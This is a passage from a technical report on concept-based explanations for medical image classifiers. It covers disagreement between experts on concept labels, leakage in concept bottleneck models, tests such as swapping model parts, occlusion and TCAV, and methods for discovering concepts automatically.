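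The coefficients are hard to compare, partly because kappa depends on how common each answer is. In Guo and colleagues' study, all three raters gave the same class to 73% of the patches. With a kappa of 0.76, this implies that chance agreement was at most about 24%. Five equally common classes would give 20%, so the 500 patches must have been spread quite evenly over the classes. In one of the study's two patient groups, however, intact and completely scarred glomeruli make up 85% of the total, and the same raters might get a different kappa on a sample with that mix.

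Comparisons within a study are safer, and they show that agreement falls as the description gets more detailed. Lomans and colleagues' five pathologists had an F1 of 0.74 for whether something was a tumour cell. By cell type, the F1 was 0.70 for typical signet ring cells, 0.34 for atypical ones and 0.23 for the remaining tumour cells. In the Gleason study, at least two of the three pathologists agreed on a single best label for 98% of the relevant image area when the label was the grade, 86% when it was the tissue feature and 68% when it was a finer subtype of the feature. These pathologists saw an earlier consensus grade for each image before they started. They could depart from it, but it probably raised their agreement on the grade and may have raised it on the features too.

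Pathologists in the Gleason study agreed well on some features and barely at all on others. Kappa was 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands, but only 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.15 for single cells. Single cells were among the rarest features, which lowers kappa, but compressed glands were not. Pathologists who agreed that a feature was present often disagreed about where it was. For each of the four features with the least agreement, 88% to 95% of the marked area was marked by only one pathologist. If GleasonXAI highlights a region as "single cells" and a pathologist sees none there, the model may be wrong, but another pathologist might well disagree with the first. One expert's judgment of whether single cells are present is therefore almost no use for checking the model.

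Agreement depends as much on how hard the cases are as on the level of detail. In *PathoGaze1.0*, mean kappa was 0.77 on slides that were either normal or had large tumour deposits, and 0.38 on slides that were either normal or had tiny ones. Participants also saw some slides a second time. They repeated their own diagnosis on 57 of 70 occasions, with an average kappa of 0.68, so they can't be expected to agree fully with each other.

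A model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other. Szolnoky and colleagues' model had an average kappa of 0.66 with the nine pathologists, higher than any of the nine had with the others. A model could get this result by reading each slide roughly as the average pathologist would, mistakes included, so the high kappa doesn't show that the model is better than the pathologists.

A different problem with public chest X-ray collections is that their labels can be wrong. The labels are mostly diagnoses and findings for models to predict, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and in many collections a program extracted them from radiologists' reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show a report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" but is labeled "pneumonia". They had two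 radiologists accept or reject the labels on a sample of images from two large collections, and report that the radiologists disagreed substantially with the labels. This is little evidence about whether radiologists agree with each other, but it does mean that a concept with a clear clinical meaning can still be mislabeled in the data given to a model.

### The same concepts with different diagnoses

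Derm7pt is a public collection of 1,011 skin lesions, each with a diagnosis and labels for seven criteria that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma, including the pigment network, streaks, and dots and globules. In *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026) asked how well anyone could diagnose these lesions from the seven labels alone.

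A lesion's profile is its full set of labels. A rule that uses only the profile must give the same answer for every lesion with that profile. Suppose there are ten lesions with three different profiles among them. The numbers for the last profile come from Derm7pt, and the rest are invented.

| Profile | Melanoma | Not melanoma | Most that a rule can get right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical network only | 0 | 4 | 4 |
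| Atypical network, blue-whitish veil | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, blue-whitish veil | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best possible rule classifies eight of the ten lesions correctly. Whichever answer it gives for the last profile, it misclassifies two lesions, so more training can't improve the result.

Derm7pt has 305 profiles, and 50 of them include both melanomas and other lesions. These conflicting profiles cover 306 images, or 30.3% of the collection. A rule can classify the other 705 images correctly because their profiles have no conflict. Choosing the more common diagnosis for each conflicting profile gets another 226 right, for a total of 931 of 1,011, or 92.1%. Labeling every lesion as not melanoma would score 75.1%. Among melanomas, 54% have a conflicting profile, compared with 22% of other lesions.

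The limit is probably lower than 92.1% for new patients. Derm7pt averages only about three images per profile, and a profile that occurs only once can't include both diagnoses. With more images, some of the profiles that now look consistent would include both.

Nápoles and colleagues also apply the limit to every "hard" concept bottleneck model, meaning one that passes on categories such as "typical" or "atypical" rather than numbers in between. They conclude that any such model with a higher accuracy on the full collection must be using leaked information. This conclusion is too strong, because their proof covers rules that treat two lesions alike whenever their human labels match, but a bottleneck model computes its own concept values from the image. If it correctly detects an atypical network that the labeller missed, it can distinguish two lesions that have the same human labels. An accuracy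 above 92.1% could therefore come from leakage or from identifying the concepts more accurately than the labeller did.

A melanoma and a harmless lesion might share a profile because a label is wrong, or because the labels are right but the vocabulary is too coarse to separate the two lesions. Nápoles and colleagues describe a pair that seems to involve both problems. According to the labels, a melanoma and a seborrheic keratosis (a harmless, waxy growth) both have hairpin-shaped blood vessels and none of the other features. But the melanoma has obvious irregular pigmentation, and the keratosis seems to have some regular pigmentation. If dermatologists confirmed this, correcting the labels would remove the conflict. The melanoma is also strongly asymmetric, a visible difference that none of the seven criteria covers. Other conflicts would remain even if every label were correct. For instance,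 irregular dots and globules with a blue-whitish veil can occur both in melanomas and in pigmented Spitz naevi, a type of mole.

Asking several dermatologists to relabel both images without seeing the diagnosis would show which problem a pair has. If their labels for the two images differ, the original labels were probably wrong. If they agree that the profiles are the same, the vocabulary is too coarse, and more careful labelling won't help. Nápoles and colleagues instead try to infer the problem from how the diagnoses are split within each profile. In the average conflicting profile, the rarer diagnosis accounts for 31% of the images. They assume that annotation noise could explain anything below 20%, and read the higher average as a sign of real clinical uncertainty. But a profile with two images, one of each diagnosis, is at 50% even if a single labelling error caused the whole conflict.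 A single wrong label can give a figure below 20% only if the profile has at least six images, and four of the five most ambiguous profiles they list have two.

### Labels from a vision-language model

Paying experts to label concepts is expensive, so some researchers get the labels from vision-language models, which are trained on images together with text. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) compared labels from three such models with the labels that came with three image collections, one of computer-drawn coloured shapes, one of celebrities' faces and one of birds. They call the labels that came with the collections expert annotations, though none of the collections is medical. In the table, the first number is precision, the share of a model's "present" labels that were correct, and the second is recall,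 the share of the concepts present that the model found.

| Source of labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO could probably replace a human labeller for the birds, but about four in five of the concepts it reported in the shapes were wrong. This is odd because the shapes have the simplest concepts, such as an object's colour. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images were too unlike the photographs the models had learned from. If so, the models may also do badly on dermoscopy and pathology images, which don't look much like ordinary photographs either. However, all three models are small by 2026 standards, and Debole and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might do better.

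The bottleneck models that learned from these labels often gave the right final answer anyway. One scored 0.99 out of 1 at classifying celebrities as male or female, but its concept values had an average AUC of 0.41, when random values would get about 0.5. An ordinary bottleneck model with human labels scored slightly lower on the task, at 0.95, but its concept AUC was 0.75, so anyone choosing between the two by their final answers alone would have picked the one with the worse explanations.

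Machine labels can also hide disagreement between experts. When three dermatologists disagree about which images show an "irregular" feature, their labels are evidence that the concept may not have a shared meaning. A vision-language model can apply one reading of "irregular" to a million images, which makes the labels look more consistent but removes that evidence.

### Clearer definitions, votes and uncertain labels

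Experts can still disagree about a concept that was defined in advance. Szolnoky and colleagues' reference labels follow a 2021 consensus definition of cribriform growth, which requires a continuous sheet of cancer cells with several holes that are visible at low magnification and no supporting tissue or mucus between the glands. Although this is much more precise than "looks like a sieve", the pathologists who made the labels still put some slides in a "borderline" category, which the main analysis counted as negative. A stricter definition can make experts more consistent by excluding doubtful cases, but those cases may still matter to the patient. The pathologists in the Gleason study also had standard terms and guidelines, but kappa for some features was still close to zero.

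Another option is to merge fine distinctions. The Gleason study trained its main models on the broader tissue features because agreement on the subtypes was so poor. In Derm7pt, if "regular" and "irregular" dots became simply "dots", dermatologists would disagree less often, but some profiles that are now distinct would become identical. The best possible accuracy from the labels could then only stay the same or fall. Any list of concepts will therefore leave some cases undecided and some labels in dispute.

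Adjudication settles a dispute by vote, by discussion or by the word of a senior expert. Having one label per case simplifies training but discards the dissenting opinion. In the Gleason study, a majority vote on tissue features would have overruled or ignored one of the three pathologists on 41% of the relevant image area, and produced no majority on another 14%. The choice of experts also affects the result. Szolnoky and colleagues took their reference labels from three pathologists whose agreement with other experts had been measured in earlier studies. On slides from familiar laboratories or scanners, the model's kappa against these labels was 0.81, compared with its average of 0.66 against the nine pathologists. The higher figure is partly a result of which pathologists supplied the reference labels.

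Nápoles and colleagues take the more drastic step of deleting the conflicting cases. Removing all 306 images leaves a collection in which the seven labels determine the diagnosis perfectly, but it also removes 136 of the 252 melanomas. Their best model on this cleaned collection was 90% accurate, while calling every remaining lesion harmless would be right about 84% of the time. The model's concept accuracy was only 70%, so many explanations would still contain a wrong concept. A milder version keeps all the melanomas and deletes only the harmless lesions that share their profiles. Either way, doctors will still see patients with lesions like the deleted ones.

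The last option is to keep the uncertainty in the label. If two of three pathologists see poorly formed glands at some point in an image, the label there can be 0.67 instead of "present". GleasonXAI learned from such labels. Its grading overlapped with the pathologists' at a Dice score of 0.713 (1 is perfect overlap), compared with 0.691 for models that learned the grades directly. The improvement is small, but the model explains its grades without losing accuracy. Rafferty and Rajan also favour keeping uncertain findings in chest X-ray labels, though they note there is no consensus on how to do it.

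Uncertain labels can change a decision. In the invented lesion model from the start of this report, suppose three dermatologists replace the value for "atypical pigment network", and two say it is present. Entering the majority vote as 1 gives a melanoma probability of 0.77. Entering 0.67, the share who said it was present, gives 0.55, which is barely above the cut-off. The second probability seems a fairer summary of what the three dermatologists know.

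But 0.67 is harder to check than "atypical". It could mean that two dermatologists are certain and the third is certain of the opposite, or that all three think the network is somewhat irregular. Probabilistic concept bottleneck models give each concept a range of possible values with probabilities, but a wide range doesn't show why the value is uncertain. A dermatologist can dispute the claim that a lesion's network is atypical by looking at the lesion, but to check the claim that two in three of her colleagues would call it atypical, she has to ask them. Values between 0 and 1 also leave more room for leakage than plain categories do.

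## Does the model use a concept as its name suggests?

Suppose that a concept bottleneck model gives two skin lesions values of 0.91 and 0.99 for "irregular border". A reader would take both values to mean "present", and a dermatologist who looks at the photographs agrees that both borders are irregular. But the model classifies the first lesion as benign and the second as a melanoma, because its decision changes at 0.95. The difference between the two values may come from something other than the border, such as a blue-whitish veil, ink on the skin, or anything else in the training photographs that helped to separate melanomas from harmless lesions. The dermatologist can therefore confirm that the concept is correct for both lesions and still not know why they got different diagnoses.

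This is leakage, and concept accuracy doesn't reveal it. Researchers usually count a value above 0.5 as "present", so both values are correct.

### How a value picks up a second meaning

Rounding these soft values to 0 or 1, as a hard bottleneck does, would stop the leak in this example, because both lesions would get a 1 and the border value could no longer separate them. Hard values can still leak, but only if the model changes an answer from "present" to "absent" or back, which an expert might notice. Rounding also discards real uncertainty, such as a 0.67 that records a split between three dermatologists.

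The training method matters too. The decision function *f* of an independent bottleneck has learned only from 0s and 1s, so it has no reason to treat 0.91 and 0.99 very differently. In a sequential one, *f* can use any accidental difference between the values that the concept predictor *g* produces. Joint training goes further, because it rewards *g* for creating such differences. It minimises

decision loss + λ × concept loss

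where λ sets how much the concept labels count. With the usual loss, each part is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

An invented example shows how strong the reward can be. Suppose *f* computes the melanoma probability as 1/(1 + e^−s), with s = 50 × value − 47.5. A value of 0.91 then gives a probability of 0.12, and 0.99 gives 0.88. If *g* raised the harmless lesion's value from 0.91 to 0.99, its concept loss would fall by 0.08, because the border really is irregular. But *f* would then classify the lesion as a melanoma, and the decision loss would rise by 2.0. So with this *f*, the leak lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 24.

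### One concept that does the work of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found leakage in models trained with only one concept each. They used the knee x-rays and ten concepts that Koh and colleagues had used. A single concept, such as the size of a bone spur, shouldn't be enough to predict the arthritis grade well. For comparison, they gave the independent model's *f* the true value of the concept. The table shows the typical error in the predicted grade.

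| Model | One concept (range over the ten concepts) | All ten concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The best joint model with one concept predicted the grade almost as accurately as the joint model with all ten. Predicting the grade from that concept's true value gave an error of 0.80, while using the joint model's value gave 0.44. The number labeled as that one concept therefore contained most of the model's information about the grade.

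Finer measurement can't explain the joint models' results. Radiologists grade these concepts in whole steps, so a continuous value might measure the same bone spur more finely. But the sequential models also had continuous values and learned from the same labels, and their error for the same concept was 0.75. Finer measurement might explain why the sequential models did slightly better on average than the true values, but a little leakage would explain that equally well.

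Margeloiu and colleagues also found that, in identifying birds, a concept's importance in the joint model had little relation to its importance when *f* received true values (R² = 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match). They take this as further evidence that the joint model's concept values encode the answer. It is weaker evidence than the x-ray result, because many bird attributes occur together, and two models could rely on different attributes even if both used them as their names suggest.

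Another early test looked for unexpected information in the values. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) describes how Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) checked whether a model could predict concepts not used in its training better than by guessing. Havasi and colleagues (2022) then worked on preventing this leakage, which is especially relevant when a model has extra concepts that nobody labelled. More recent studies have looked at when leakage appears, including how it depends on the weight given to concept labels in training and on which concepts occur together in the data.

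### Does changing the value prove anything?

Changing a concept's value in a concept bottleneck model shows only that the decision depends on that number, which may encode more than the named concept. These tests are therefore still needed, although a defender of such models might argue that an intervention already proves faithfulness.

Entering the *correct* value reveals more. Suppose the dermatologist sees that the harmless lesion in the invented model has an irregular border, and replaces 0.91 with 1.00. The melanoma probability rises from 0.12 to 0.92, so correcting the concept makes a correct diagnosis wrong. Koh and colleagues saw a mild version of this when entering true values made one of their joint x-ray models slightly worse.

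Interventions can therefore expose leakage if someone enters true values for many cases and checks whether the decisions get better or worse. But interventions bypass *g*, so they test only *f* and can't show what *g* responds to in the image. This is clearest in an independent bottleneck, where *f* learned from true labels and will handle them well whether *g* detects irregular borders or the ink that a surgeon drew around them.

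### Exchanging parts between models

If "grey legs" means grey legs in two separately trained bird models, the concept predictor (*g*) of one should work with the decision function (*f*) of the other. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this by training several joint models from different random starting points and swapping these parts between them. A large fall in accuracy would suggest that each pair of *g* and *f* had learned its own code for the concepts.

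On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 labelled attributes and λ set to 1, exchanging parts between models barely changed how accurately they identified the species. Accuracy was 70.7% for the five models with their own parts and 70.2% for the 20 exchanged pairs. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also checked that *f* used the identity of each concept rather than, say, the number of concepts present. When they gave *f* the true values but shuffled which concept each value belonged to, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, the same as guessing among 200 species.

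They then reduced λ on a simpler task. Each computer-drawn image contained one shape on the left or right, and the shapes varied in colour and size. Ten concepts described these properties. The model had to sort the images into five classes, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| λ | Own parts | Exchanged parts | True concept values given to *f* | Concept values that match the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
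| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 33.8% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 51.6% |

The concept names in the third model are practically meaningless, even though all three models look excellent in the first column of results. The exchanged pairs also varied, with a standard deviation of about 25 points at λ = 0.01. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez attribute this to a few models having arrived at similar codes by chance.

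An expert would have caught the failures in the last two rows without the exchange test, because those models predicted the concepts less accurately than a predictor that always answered "absent". That predictor would match 60% of the labels, since every image has exactly four of the ten concepts. The exchange test would be more useful for a model whose concepts were accurate but still leaked information through small differences in their values, as in the border example, but neither experiment clearly produced such a model.

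As a partial remedy, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez train one *g* with five decision functions at once, and set a random fifth of the concept values to zero for each. A private code that helps only one *f* is then much less useful for training *g*. At λ = 0.1, this raised the accuracy of exchanged pairs from 26% to 49%, and a further penalty for relying on poorly detected concepts brought it to 51%. About half of the answers were still wrong, whereas giving the concept labels full weight had solved the problem completely. The remedy is therefore mainly worth considering when the labels are too noisy to enforce strictly.

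Concept predictions can also be unreliable in individual cases even when the average is good. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five concept predictors gave "grey legs" values of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model misclassified the bird as a cowbird.

A larger problem with the exchange test is that it cannot detect a mistake that all the models share. In an example from Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, wings always appear against a blue background. Every *g* could learn to detect the background instead of the wings, and exchanging them would not reduce performance. To find such a mistake, someone has to check what in the image affects the concept value.

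### Which part of the image does the value follow?

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to trace concept values back to the pixels in bird images. The value for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the legs. This happened in independent models as well as joint ones, so leakage from the diagnosis, or here the species, can't be the whole explanation. The models had predicted the concepts correctly on these images, so a bird expert would have confirmed the predictions.

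The likely cause is the labels. In this version of the bird collection, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if a branch hides the legs or the bird is a female with different colouring. A model can therefore predict the leg-colour label from anything that identifies the species. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used photographs from the same collection, so their models could have passed the exchange test this way.

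Furby and colleagues tested that explanation with pictures of three playing cards. The concepts are the cards themselves, so the evidence for "four of clubs" should be on that card. The researchers divided the credit for a concept's value among the pixels and measured what share of the positive credit fell on the right card. When the combinations of cards varied enough, the share was between 70% and 80% for most cards. For a network trained without concept labels, it was between 30% and 40%, about what an even spread over the three cards would give.

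In another version, each type of poker hand always had the same three cards. The two, three and four of hearts, for example, only appeared together. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than in the other versions, but for most cards the credit was no longer assigned to the right place. The model could report all three hearts by recognising any one of them, so it didn't have to tell them apart. It did better on cards that appeared in more than one type of hand, and located the four of clubs and the four of spades correctly.

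These concept values also contained information that the true labels did not. Furby and colleagues trained small networks to predict each card from the value for another card, and compared the results with predictions from the true labels. The value for the four of clubs predicted the six and nine of diamonds well. The true yes-or-no label can't do this, because several types of hand lack the four of clubs and only one of them contains those two diamonds. The value can carry the extra information because it is a number between 0 and 1.

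Results for chest x-rays were more mixed. Furby and colleagues trained models on 13 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and compared the saliency maps with areas that radiologists had outlined. When the findings varied from patient to patient, the maps differed between findings and often overlapped the outlined area. Even then, on average less than 40% of the saliency fell inside the outline for every finding. When the same findings always occurred together, their maps all looked much alike. Furby's doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), likewise links correlated concepts to values that respond to unrelated parts of the image.

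The right share is hard to specify, because a large outline collects more credit by chance than a small one, and some evidence properly lies outside the outline. For example, radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing it with the width of the chest. Even when the credit falls in exactly the right place, the model may not be using the concept as named. A value that depends only on a lesion's border might follow the border's colour rather than its irregularity. Margeloiu and colleagues also warn that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

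Hiding part of the image is a more direct test. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) did this with 40 photographs of the retina from four public collections. The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions and made 50 versions with different regions blacked out. Then they recorded how the values changed for three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The values came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model that answered questions about the photographs.

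For each concept, a simpler model learned to predict the change in value from the regions that were hidden, which gives an estimate of how important each region is. Mollapour and colleagues then score five things:

- **Attribution accuracy:** whether the important regions are the ones that contain the concept.
- **Fidelity:** how well the simpler model predicts the changes.
- **Faithfulness:** whether hiding more of the concept's own evidence changes its value more.
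- **Stability:** how much the explanation overlaps with the original after someone adds a date or a hospital logo to the photograph.
- **Consistency:** how little the importance scores vary when the same photograph goes through the analysis again.

This experiment does not include a diagnosis. "Faithfulness" here means that the concept's value depends on the right evidence in the image, whereas elsewhere in this report it means that the decision depends on the concept. A system could pass Mollapour and colleagues' test even if its diagnosis did not depend on the concept.

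The scores for blood vessels show how much a single concept's scores on these qualities can differ. They are for IDRiD, one of the four collections, unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Measure | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution accuracy (AUC, 0.5 is chance) | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Fidelity (R², all concepts and collections) | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Faithfulness (correlation) | 0.42 | 0.70 |
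| Stability with a date added (1 is full overlap) | 0.66 to 0.72 (all collections) | 0.97 |
| Stability with a logo added | 0.25 to 0.43 (all collections) | 0.99 |

MedSAM's explanation pointed to the right places, but it changed a lot when a logo appeared in the picture. The vision-language model's value responded more reliably to hidden vessels, but its important regions were hardly better than random. Neither system was more reliable on every test, and their ranking also varied by concept.

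High stability can be misleading, because an explanation that stayed the same whatever the photograph showed would get a perfect stability score. Adding a date had almost no effect on the vision-language model's explanations for lesions, with overlaps of 0.98 to 1.00. Yet hiding the lesions had only a weak and statistically insignificant relation to the value in all four collections.

The measurement may also have problems. In one collection, the attribution AUC for the vision-language model's vessel concept was 0.08 or 0.03, depending on one of the method's settings. Random importance scores would give about 0.5, so the method's scores ranked the regions almost exactly backwards. Seven regions are also very few for vessels that branch across the whole retina.

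### Removing a concept from a finished model

A classifier without a concept layer has no value to overwrite. The analyst can instead try to delete the concept from the classifier's internal activity. If *a* is the activity for one image and *v* is the concept activation vector, the activity without the concept is *a* minus its projection on *v*:

a′ = a − ((a · v) / (v · v)) v

For instance, if *a* is (2, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the projection is (1.2, 1.6) and *a′* is (0.8, −0.6). Nothing is left in the direction of *v*, since *a′* · *v* = 0. The analyst runs the remaining layers on *a′* and measures how much the melanoma score changes. She should also remove random directions of the same length for comparison, because any damage to the activity may change the score.

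Setting the activity along *v* to zero tests whether the decision uses that direction, which is closer to the question than testing whether the concept is detectable somewhere in the classifier. If the score doesn't change, the classifier may still carry the same information in another direction. If the score does change, part of the reason may be that zero is an unnatural value. Lesions without an atypical network may not have zero activity along *v*, so deleting the direction isn't the same as showing the classifier a lesion with a typical network.

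The most serious problem is that *v* may represent more than one concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call such vectors entangled in *Explaining Explainability*. They trained networks on computer-drawn shapes and controlled which properties occurred together. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related. When only triangles could be red, the two vectors were slightly similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, they were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

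Removing one of two entangled concepts removes much of the other. If the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had a cosine similarity of 0.9, deleting "red" would leave only 44% of the length of the "triangle" vector. The decision might then change because the network could no longer recognise triangles, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the decision depended on colour.

TCAV scores also depend on *v*, so they have the same weakness. Nicolson and colleagues looked at the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. In the network trained on all combinations, only "stripes" and "triangle" had consistently high TCAV scores. In the network whose training data had no red shapes except triangles, "red" had a high score too. That network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use colour, and they attribute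 the high score for "red" to the entangled vectors.

That is probably right, but perfect accuracy doesn't prove it. Red was a genuine clue in this training set, and a network could give it a little weight without ever making a mistake. TCAV counts only the direction of an effect, so even a tiny effect would be enough for a high score. Recolouring the same triangles and comparing the network's outputs would show whether colour affects them.

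The result can also depend on which layer the analyst chooses. Nicolson and colleagues compared whether concepts raised or lowered the score at different layers. For 23% of the concept-class pairs in the drawn shapes and 14% in a set of ordinary photographs, at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result from the rest. The researchers recommend testing several layers and checking that related concepts have the expected relations.

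They applied this advice to a melanoma classifier, using concept labels from Derm7pt. With random images as the comparison set, the linear classifiers that produce the vectors recognised the medical concepts with only 50% to 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Using lesions that lacked the feature as the comparison set raised accuracy to 60% to 75%. For rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which have no medical meaning, accuracy was 80% to 90%.

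The better medical vectors had another fault. The vector for "regular" blood vessels was more similar to the one for "irregular" vessels than to any other, even though these concepts are opposites and their vectors should point in different directions. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both vectors used the same comparison set of lesions without visible vessels. If so, each vector mostly represented the presence of visible vessels, whatever their pattern.

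Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical vectors can produce meaningful TCAV scores, but an expert who saw only the scores would have had little reason to doubt them. Atypical and irregular features pushed the classifier towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. The scores were also similar for both comparison sets, even though the vectors from one set could barely detect the concepts.

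## Where do concepts come from when nobody fixes the list?

Researchers can only remove a concept from a classifier, or measure the classifier's sensitivity to it, if someone has named the concept. They therefore often leave the list of concepts open, and what an expert has to check depends on how they do this.

| How the list arises | Example | What an expert has to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An algorithm finds a pattern, and a person or a language model names it | A group of similar image pieces that someone calls "jersey" | Whether the examples have something in common, whether the name describes it, and whether the decision depends on it |
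| A language model writes the list for each task | "Lays 4-6 white eggs" for a bird | Whether the statement is true, whether a photograph could show it, and whether the model's value follows it |
| The list changes while people use the model | A fifth concept joins the four in a lesion model | The new concept, and whether the old ones still have the same values and weights |

### Clustering pieces of images

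Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE). It needs only a trained classifier and about 50 images of one class, such as police vans, and works in four steps:

1. Cut each image into 15 large pieces, then separately into 50 smaller ones and 80 smaller still. The sizes are meant to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
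2. Enlarge each piece to the size of a full image, run it through the classifier and record the activity at one layer.
3. Group the pieces with similar activity, and discard those that fit their group poorly.
4. Compute a TCAV score for each group, to see how often the concept raises the score for the class.

Fifty images give 7,250 pieces. At the end, a person looks at examples from each group of pieces and decides what they show. For basketball photographs, the most important group showed the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then looked at 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48. Someone listing concepts for basketball would start with the ball and might never test the jersey.

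ACE can miss rare patterns because it needs enough similar image pieces to form a group. This is deliberate, since grass under a single police van is little help in recognizing police vans, but an uncommon sign on a skin lesion could also be missed. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) adds that cutting images into segments could bias the explanations. The classifier learned from whole photographs and may react oddly to a piece surrounded by blank space.

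### Splitting activity into parts

ACE also has to put each piece in one group, even if the piece shows two things. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoid this by treating the activity for each piece as a sum of concepts. They take *n* rectangular crops of images and record *p* numbers for each crop at one layer, which gives a table *A* with *n* rows and *p* columns. Then they look for two smaller tables such that

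A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of *W* is a concept, stored as a pattern of activity, and *U* lists how much of each concept every crop contains. The algorithm, called non-negative matrix factorisation, chooses *U* and *W* to make the squared difference between *A* and *UWᵀ* as small as it can without using negative numbers.

Suppose the layer has only three numbers and there are two concepts, with patterns (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A crop with activity (4, 1, 3) contains two units of the first concept and one of the second. If the first is strongest in crops of saw blades and the second in crops of tree trunks, the crop probably shows a saw cutting a trunk. Since no amount can be negative, one concept can't cancel another, which makes the parts easier to interpret.

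The analyst still chooses the number of concepts. The layer matters too, because layers near the output tend to merge different things that belong to the same class. If a person judges a concept to be muddled, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises the model's activity on them at an earlier layer.

Fel and colleagues collect the images that the classifier assigned to a class, including its mistakes, because they want to explain the classifier and not the correct labels. One classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts seemed to be dirt and ski pants, and people often wear ski pants when they shovel snow. To measure influence, CRAFT varies the amounts of all the concepts and estimates how much of the change in the output is due to each. Fel and colleagues prefer this to TCAV's derivatives, which get noisier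 the further the layer is from the output.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the activity *a* as a list of features *h*, and to rebuild the activity from that list. The encoder computes the features, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation, *â*:

h = ReLU(W_E (a − b) + c)

â = W_D h + b

The *W*s, *b* and *c* are numbers that the autoencoder learns. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so a feature can be completely inactive. Training minimises the average over all images of

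‖a − â‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_m)

The first part of the loss penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises active features. The analyst sets λ, the price of activity.

To see the effect of this penalty, suppose that a feature's pattern has length 1, doesn't overlap with any other pattern, and is present in the activity with strength *s*. If the feature has the value *h*, it contributes (*s* − *h*)² + λ*h* to the loss. The best value is *s* − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 2, a pattern of strength 5 gets the value 4, and a pattern of strength 0.8 gets 0 and is left out of the explanation. Raising λ therefore makes explanations shorter but understates strong patterns and drops faint ones. A faint pattern can still matter, because the classifier may give it a large weight.

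*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, by De Santis and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Milan and MIT, applies this to a classifier of seven types of skin lesion. The autoencoder had 512 features, and an average image activated about 17 of them. The researchers removed rarely active features as long as this barely affected the classifier's predictions, and they merged duplicates, which left 73 concepts. No single group of settings worked for all their image collections, so they chose settings partly by looking at the images that most strongly activated randomly chosen features and judging whether those features seemed interpretable. Other settings would have given a different list, and a second run with the same settings might have too.

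Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) explain in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* that clustering, factorisation and sparse autoencoders all approximate the model's activity as amounts multiplied by patterns, but differ in the restrictions they place on the amounts and patterns. Clustering allows one pattern per piece, the factorisation in CRAFT allows any non-negative mixture, and a sparse autoencoder penalises every active feature.

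### Learning the concepts with the classifier

In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues present BotCL (Bottleneck Concept Learner), which learns its concepts and its classifier together instead of analysing a finished classifier. It starts with a fixed number of concepts that have no meaning yet, for example 50 for photographs of birds. For each concept, the network computes how well every region of the image matches it and combines the matches into a value between 0 and 1. A linear classifier then classifies the image from these values alone. Training rewards accuracy, concepts that look similar wherever they occur and differ from each other, and similar concepts in images of the same class.

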